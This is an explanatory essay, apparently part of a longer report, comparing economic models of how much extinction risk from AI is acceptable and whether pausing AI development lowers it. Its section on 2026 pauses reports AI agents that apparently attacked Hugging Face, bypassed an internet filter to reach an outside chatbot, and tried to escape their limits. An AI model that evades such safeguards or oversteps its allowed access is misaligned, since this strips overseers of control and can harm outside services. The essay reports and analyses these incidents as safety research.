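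Economists and philosophers who agree on a 2% discount rate for climate policy could still disagree about AI. In Jones's model, if births match deaths, a planner using the economists' median values would accept any risk short of certainty in return for infinite consumption. A planner using the philosophers' values would accept a risk of only about 5%, though no individual philosopher gave that exact pair of values. Most of this gap comes from γ. If γ were 2 for both groups, the cutoffs would be 2.9% for the economists and 0.5% for the philosophers.

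Some experts also included extinction risk in their figures for pure time preference; one economist suggested about 0.2%. The medians therefore reflect beliefs about that risk as well as moral views.

Economists increasingly question whether all public projects should have the same discount rate. In a later survey, *The discounting premium puzzle*, three-quarters of respondents wanted the rate to depend on a project's risks. On average, they gave railways a higher rate than hospitals or climate measures.

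A planner who can't decide between discount rates could average the weights they imply. Suppose zero and 2% seem equally likely to be right. The average weight on well-being in 100 years is 57%, the same as under a rate of about 0.6%. After a thousand years it is 50%, the same as under a rate of 0.07%. The lower rate eventually dominates the average because the higher one gives distant years almost no weight. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to climate damage. Averaging moral views this way is more controversial than averaging forecasts.

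### What less discounting does to the risk cutoff

In Jones's model, the discount rate on society's total well-being is

D = ρ − b + m

Here b is the birth rate and m is the death rate. Births are subtracted because a growing population adds to total well-being. In his baseline, D is 2%.

With γ = 2, a future with infinite consumption is worth 7/D. Without AI, the future is worth 1/(D + g₀) less, where g₀ is ordinary growth, so the cutoff is

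δ* = (1/7) · D/(D + g₀)

As D falls towards zero, the cutoff does too, because what people stand to lose, 7/D, grows without limit, while the benefit of getting rich sooner can't exceed 1/g₀. That limit is 50 units of utility when ordinary growth is 2%. A planner who discounted only for Stern's 0.1% chance of extinction, with a stable population, would accept a risk of at most 0.7% for infinite consumption.

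This result depends on growth continuing without AI. If g₀ were zero, later generations would never catch up, and the cutoff would stay at 14% however little the planner discounted the future.

Jones also found that less discounting has the opposite effect if AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5%. The first and third rows of this table give his figures for infinite consumption with γ = 2, and the other rows follow from his formula:

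| D without AI | Cutoff, death rate unchanged | Cutoff, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 52% |
| 0.55% | 3.1% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 2.9% | any risk short of certainty |

The 91% cutoff comes almost entirely from population. Halving the death rate lowers D from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes a permanent utility of 7 worth 14,000 instead of 1,273, or 11 times as much. To multiply the value of the future by 11, a planner will accept a risk of up to about ten in eleven. Wealth hardly affects the cutoff, which is also 91% if γ is 3.

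Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths mean permanently faster population growth. If births would match deaths without AI, his figures imply a pure time preference of 0.55% and a population that grows by 0.5% a year with AI. After 500 years, the population would be 12 times as large as it would be without AI. If pure time preference is zero, the same figures imply a birth rate of 0.45%. The population would then shrink to 6% of its present size after 500 years without AI, compared with 78% with AI. In that case, most of the benefit of AI would come from greatly slowing the population's decline.

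The 52% cutoff in the second row shows what longer lives are worth without this effect. It applies to a planner who counts only people now alive and has no pure time preference, so births drop out of the formula and only the 1% death rate remains.

Jones recognises that permanent population growth might seem to drive his result, so he gives another example with a fixed lifespan. The same number of people, N, are born every year, and each lives for LE years with a constant yearly utility. Without discounting, yearly welfare in this world is

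W = (1 − δ) · N · LE · u(c)

If AI doubles life expectancy, the population eventually doubles and then stays there. Total well-being doubles too, so the planner will accept a risk of up to 50%. Jones concludes that permanent population growth isn't important to his argument. The cutoff is high without such growth, but the growth raises it from 50% to 91%.

The 50% cutoff also depends on lifespans never doubling without AI. Suppose ordinary medicine would double them 200 years later than AI would. Ignoring the time the population takes to adjust, AI would then add 200 years' worth of today's total well-being. That gain would justify a risk of at most 1% if humanity would otherwise last for 10,000 years, and at most 0.01% if it would last for a million.

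## Whether slowing AI would make future people safer

A planner who gives great weight to future people will give up years of growth to lower the chance of extinction. But slowing AI makes future people safer only if it removes more danger than people face during the delay. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and the AI systems already in use could all do permanent harm while people wait for safer AI.

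In *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Cowen recommended in December 2025, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress often lowers total risk. Other economists have built models in which waiting is the better choice. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they consider different kinds of danger.

### Time spent in danger

The total danger from a state risk depends on how long people are exposed to it. Suppose today's technology carries a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and in 100 years people will have technology that removes the danger. The chance of extinction before then is 9.5%. If progress were twice as fast, the danger would last 50 years and the chance would be 4.9%.

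In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the total danger as

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Here A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly risk at that level, and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. The chance of never suffering a man-made extinction is e^(−X). Doubling the speed halves the risk from passing through any range of technology levels, even one more dangerous than the present. The yearly risk would rise sooner, but people would get through the dangerous range in half the time.

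If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, extinction is certain at any speed of progress. So in this simple model, faster progress either lowers the chance of extinction or leaves it at 100%. Stopping progress for good is the worst choice, because a world that froze its technology at a 0.1% yearly risk would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. Going back to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help either, since people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

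But a planner who counts future people should also care when extinction comes. Even if extinction is certain eventually, a yearly risk of 0.1% leaves humanity 1,000 more years on average, and 0.2% leaves 500. With eight billion people alive at a time and lives of 80 years, the extra 500 years would add 50 billion lives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster progress can shorten a doomed civilisation's life expectancy.

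### Whether richer societies buy more safety

Speed helps only if safer technology lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to because people care more about safety as they get richer. Their planner decides what share of possible consumption, x, people actually enjoy, and gives up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

Technology raises the risk, and giving up consumption for safety lowers it. While people are fairly poor, the planner lets them consume everything, so the risk rises. As they get richer, the planner gives up more and more of their consumption, and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and have long used the idea to explain why pollution often gets worse and then better as countries grow rich.

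In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's worked example, which uses several numbers chosen for illustration, the yearly extinction risk is 0.1% today, rises for about 25 years and then declines. Humanity has a 65% chance of surviving for good. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If AI caused the leap but carried a one-time extinction risk of 1.1%, that risk would cancel the whole benefit.

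Survival in this model also requires a curvature, γ, above 1. At 1 or below, the planner values extra consumption too much to ever spend enough on safety, and extinction is certain. Evidence from people's own choices about safety implied a γ between 0.3 and 1.5, so it doesn't establish that γ exceeds 1. Even with γ = 1.5, the yearly risk in the example eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes 173 years to halve.

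It must also be possible to buy safety. In the formula, β has to be larger than α, which means the risk would fall if society put every gain in output into safety and held consumption constant. That seems reasonable for pandemics, where money pays for vaccines and better ventilation, but it is less clear for an AI that nobody knows how to control.

David Thorstad raised a related objection to the first version of the paper, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2020. Harris explains that this version linked the danger to how much people consume, whereas the most worrying dangers seem to come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their later model answers this criticism because its danger comes from technology itself. But part of the objection still applies, because if consuming less does little to protect against the worst technologies, a richer society's willingness to pay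 for safety won't make it safe.

Their main claim has also changed. In 2020 Aschenbrenner found that faster growth raises risk at first but helps in the long run. The 2024 version says that acceleration typically increases risk only when policy fails badly or when speed itself is dangerous. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". People have to choose between consumption and safety only when growth is faster than that rate.

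### When speed itself is dangerous

Some dangers come from the act of developing a technology. If two experiments each have a 1% chance of killing everyone, the total risk is about 2% whether they both happen this year or a decade apart. Only cancelling an experiment would lower it. Jones's deployment model treats AI this way, so it doesn't address speed.

But speed adds risk if scientists who run both experiments at once have less time to check each one. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the danger per year is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). With policy held fixed, doubling the speed multiplies the total transition risk by 2^(ζ−1). The total stays the same if ζ is 1, rises by 41% if ζ is 1.5, and falls by 29% if ζ is 0.5.

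The case for faster progress is stronger when policy responds well to risk. Once the planner has begun to give up consumption for safety, with γ = 1.5 and β = 2, faster progress lowers the total risk unless ζ is above 5. This is because one precaution can cover many experiments. Testing sewage for new viruses, for example, protects people from every laboratory in the city. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula overstates this effect, because many precautions, such as the safety equipment in each laboratory, have to be bought again for every experiment.

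When both kinds of risk exist, the safest speed balances them. Suppose that at full speed, people are ten years away from an AI that would end all other dangers, and that those dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk. Suppose too that developing the AI at half speed would halve the risk of developing it. The safest speeds are then:

| Risk from developing AI at full speed | Safest speed | Time until the AI arrives | Total risk at full speed | Total risk at the safest speed |
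|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | full speed | 10 years | about 2% | about 2% |
| 4% | half | 20 years | about 5% | about 4% |
| 16% | a quarter | 40 years | about 17% | about 8% |

The safest speed is above zero in every row, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result requires, but in the last row it is only a quarter of full speed. A planner who knows only that the safest speed is above zero can't tell whether today's speed is too high.

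2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business newsletter, goes further than the paper and concludes that slowing down usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely. It quotes a passage from the paper's December version stating that the safest growth rate remains positive "as long as there is any state risk at all". The same passage also states that faster growth increases transition risk if the danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments.

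### From technology in general to AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest when applied to technology as a whole. If every technology arrives sooner, engineered viruses do, but so do vaccines. But AI could advance much faster than the measures that would make it safe.

The paper itself gives an example of this. Suppose the danger at time t equals the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + t)², because institutions and safety tools improve over time regardless of how fast technology advances. If technology doesn't advance at all, the total danger is 1 and humanity has a 37% chance of surviving. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total danger is 2 and the chance falls to 14%. If it grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, the chance is zero.

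Legislatures, courts and treaty negotiations seem likely to move at the same pace however fast AI advances. Safety research may speed up, because AI can help do it. If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, the example no longer applies and the simpler model becomes a better guide.

Rising wealth also protects society slowly. At 2% growth, incomes double in 35 years, but some forecasters expect the most dangerous part of AI development to last less than two years. Growth from AI could make people rich faster. They would still have to notice, vote and build safeguards within that period, whereas the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model adjusts policy instantly.

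Critics of AI also rarely ask for all technology to stop. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humanity doesn't have to choose between accepting AI's risks and letting civilisation fade away. A ban on the most capable AI systems would leave people free to develop vaccines, clean energy and narrower software. The economy would keep growing, so the argument that stagnation guarantees extinction wouldn't fully apply.

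*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes a similar view of the order in which technologies arrive. It suggests that if transformative AI could come soon, spending several years advancing protective technologies first might be quite valuable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for making pathogens may lower risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything. They favour well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow general progress.

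Slowing AI would still expose people to the other dangers for longer if AI would eventually remove them. If those dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk, a ten-year delay lowers humanity's chance of survival by about one percentage point. If AI would leave those dangers as they are, a delay would not increase the risk from them, because people would face them either way.

### Waiting to learn

A delay can also give people time to learn whether a technology is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a planner who doesn't know whether a new technology will turn out to be disastrous. The planner can adopt it in one sector of the economy at a time. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back.

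Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that the technology is disastrous. Suppose the planner initially thinks there is a 20% chance that it is, and that a disaster, if one is coming, has a 10% chance of occurring each year. After ten years without a disaster, the planner's estimate falls to about 8%, and after twenty to about 3%. The planner therefore starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and adds the others later. Adoption is usually slow at first and then speeds up.

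Acemoglu and Lensman also find that it can be best to adopt a technology more slowly when it promises faster growth. They assume that a more capable technology brings larger benefits but also does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay hardly matters by comparison.

In one example, a new technology is already twice as productive as the old one, but the planner sees a 10% chance that it is disastrous and a 50% chance that a sector using it can't switch back to the old one. The discount rate is 5%, and the old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new technology improves by 3% a year, the planner adopts it in any sector where a disaster would do damage worth up to 2.7 times what the sector produces with it. If it improves by 4% a year, that limit falls to 1.8 times.

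This caution arises because people can make up for a late start but not for an irreversible mistake. It doesn't depend on valuing lives apart from output, since Acemoglu and Lensman's planner adds up only output minus damage and isn't risk-averse. Their result is a reason to doubt that only unusual moral views could justify going slowly.

The argument that slowing AI gives people time to learn about its dangers fits some dangers better than others. Disinformation or damage to schools could appear in one sector first, and people could learn from it how to protect the rest. But if a single deployment could kill everyone, keeping AI out of hospitals and banks would not limit the harm, and nobody would be left to learn from it. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. If people discover most of its faults by using it, they learn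 less by waiting.

Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector could correct this. If governments can't do that, they can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. Neither measure determines when to build a system that puts everybody at risk at once.

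### Waiting for safer AI

Damon Binder's model deals with that decision directly. Humanity faces a yearly extinction risk, h, from everything except the new AI. Deploying the AI carries a one-time extinction risk, p, which falls as people learn to make it safer. A successful AI ends the other dangers. Humanity should keep waiting as long as

−p′ / (1 − p) > h

The left side is the yearly rate at which waiting improves the chance that deployment succeeds. The right side is the yearly chance that something else kills everyone first. If p falls at a constant rate r, the planner should deploy once it reaches

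p* = h / (h + r)

With a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes and an AI risk that falls at 10% a year, p* is about 1%. If the AI would carry a 20% risk today, people should wait 30 years. They would lose about three percentage points to other dangers during that time, but their overall chance of survival would rise from 80% to 96%. Other values give very different delays, again for a 20% risk today:

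| Rate at which AI risk falls | Other yearly danger | Best delay | AI risk at deployment | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 0.1% | 79 years | 9.1% | 84% |
| 10% a year | 0.1% | 30 years | 1.0% | 96% |
| 50% a year | 0.1% | 9 years | 0.2% | 99% |
| 1% a year | 1% | none | 20% | 80% |
| 10% a year | 1% | 8 years | 9.1% | 84% |
| 50% a year | 1% | 5 years | 2.0% | 94% |

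Counting future people lengthens the delay in Binder's model. Bostrom gets shorter delays from a similar rule because his planner also counts living people who would die of ordinary causes during the delay. Those deaths have no weight in Binder's model because they don't end humanity. A planner who cares about both future people and people alive now would choose a delay between the two.

Binder's model doesn't support a permanent ban. If other dangers carry a constant yearly risk, they will eventually kill everyone, so even a dangerous AI is better than none. This conclusion depends on AI being the only way to end those dangers, which supporters of a long ban deny.

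Houlden's extension of Jones's model includes the value of growth as well as survival. It assumes that the economy grows by 30% a year with AI and 2% without it, and that AI carries a 1% yearly risk for as long as it runs. Each year of pausing before AI runs lowers the later yearly risk, for example by 10%. Houlden originally reported that planners with a high curvature should not pause at all. In August 2025 he announced that his code had produced answers that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall, and that some pauses are worthwhile when the code is corrected.

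With γ = 2, the best pause in his model is about 14 years at a discount rate of 2% and about 24 years at 1%. After the 14-year pause, the AI's yearly risk has fallen to about 0.25%. The planner then runs the AI for six years instead of two and a half, and the total risk of extinction falls from 2.4% to 1.5%. People end up richer and safer than they would have without the pause, but they get there later.

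These results depend heavily on how much the pause reduces the danger. If a year of pausing lowered it by only 2%, the planner with a 2% discount rate shouldn't pause. Houlden points out that stopping alone is unlikely to make AI safer, and that a pause would have to come with investment in safety research.

### What a year or two could buy

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. He argued that slower capability gains could give researchers another year or two to work on alignment, study what happens inside AI systems, and test them. He also thinks today's AI models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

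At the 10% rate in Binder's example, one extra year would lower a 20% extinction risk to 18%, and two would lower it to 16%. Other dangers, at 0.1% a year, would add about 0.2 percentage points over two years, so the delay would be worthwhile by a wide margin. The benefit could also be much larger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a short period of very fast progress in which AI takes over AI research. In this model, a year's pause at the start of that period would cut a 20% risk to about 8%.

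Gan's fast period lasts 18 months, from when AI can do all software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that without regulation this period carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI, and that a strict safety regime could lower the chance to about 40%. Gan uses both estimates and treats the regime as a 12-month pause. He calculates that, to produce this reduction, each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger.

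So Gan's figures can't confirm that a pause would work this well, since he built that judgement into them. The 75% is also far above the 5% to 10% medians in surveys of AI researchers. What he adds is an account of when a pause helps. The value of one more month is

m · A − w

Here m is the rate at which a month of research reduces later danger, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the monthly danger from AI that people already use. At the start, A is large and w is small, so a month of waiting would be worthwhile even if safety research were only about one-fiftieth as productive as Gan assumes.

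After about 16 months of the 18-month fast period, each month of pausing starts to add more danger than it removes, because the current AI is already very dangerous and little of the later danger remains to be prevented. A pause on development stops companies from building a stronger model, but people can still be exposed to danger from the current one because customers keep using it.

How the companies use a pause matters almost as much as when they start it. If they move the computing power they used for capability research into safety research, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. If they use it all to serve customers instead, safety knowledge grows at only half its usual rate. If safety research achieves nothing, the pause only adds risk.

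The best time to pause could also be later. If stronger models made safety research three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what researchers learned early on no longer applied, Gan's best start date for the pause would move to the ninth month. Pausing then would lower the risk only slightly, to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

Gan also estimates what customers would lose. One of his policies devotes a year to safety research, then resumes development while using all spare computing power for more safety work. If safety research is about 30% less productive than he assumes elsewhere, the chance of catastrophe under this policy is 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it in the first two. For a planner who values lives apart from output, this is a small loss if the figures are anywhere near right.

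### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents appeared to have attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

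On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI then announced a broader pause in training its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

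These events show that a company can stop valuable work when it finds a problem, but they are much weaker evidence about whether stopping lowers the risk of extinction. Nobody knows what would have happened without the August pause. The second incident, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its large run, therefore doesn't prove that the pause failed, and a quiet autumn wouldn't have proved that it worked. The companies were also repairing specific security failures, which takes weeks, while learning how to give a very capable AI goals that people can trust may take years.

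In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, says that AI safety needs progress on safety itself, good methods of evaluating risk, and restraint in building more capable systems. A pause provides only restraint. If OpenAI had published how often its agents tried to escape their limits before and after each pause, under the same tests, outsiders could at least have judged whether the pauses had produced progress on safety.

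### Pausing alone

A company that pauses may also let a more reckless one get ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading company's AI would carry a 20% extinction risk now and 15% after a two-year pause, while a rival's AI would carry 40%. If the pause gives the rival a 10% chance of deploying first, the total risk falls to 17.5%. If it gives the rival a 30% chance, the total risk rises to 22.5%. The pause makes people safer only if the rival's chance of deploying first is below 20%.

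How long the leading country can safely wait depends on the size of its lead. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leader is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and expects the rival to need about a year to catch up if the leader stops. On that estimate, one country could wait alone for the first of Amodei's two years but not the second. Gan calculates that if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy can both keep the danger under his monthly limit and finish within a year of the original date.

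A government could make every company in its own country wait, and an agreement between governments could cover foreign rivals too. But in late September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). He and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force. His vow makes it more likely that any company that pauses will do so alone, which is when the danger from rivals is greatest, though it doesn't change how much safety a shared pause would provide.
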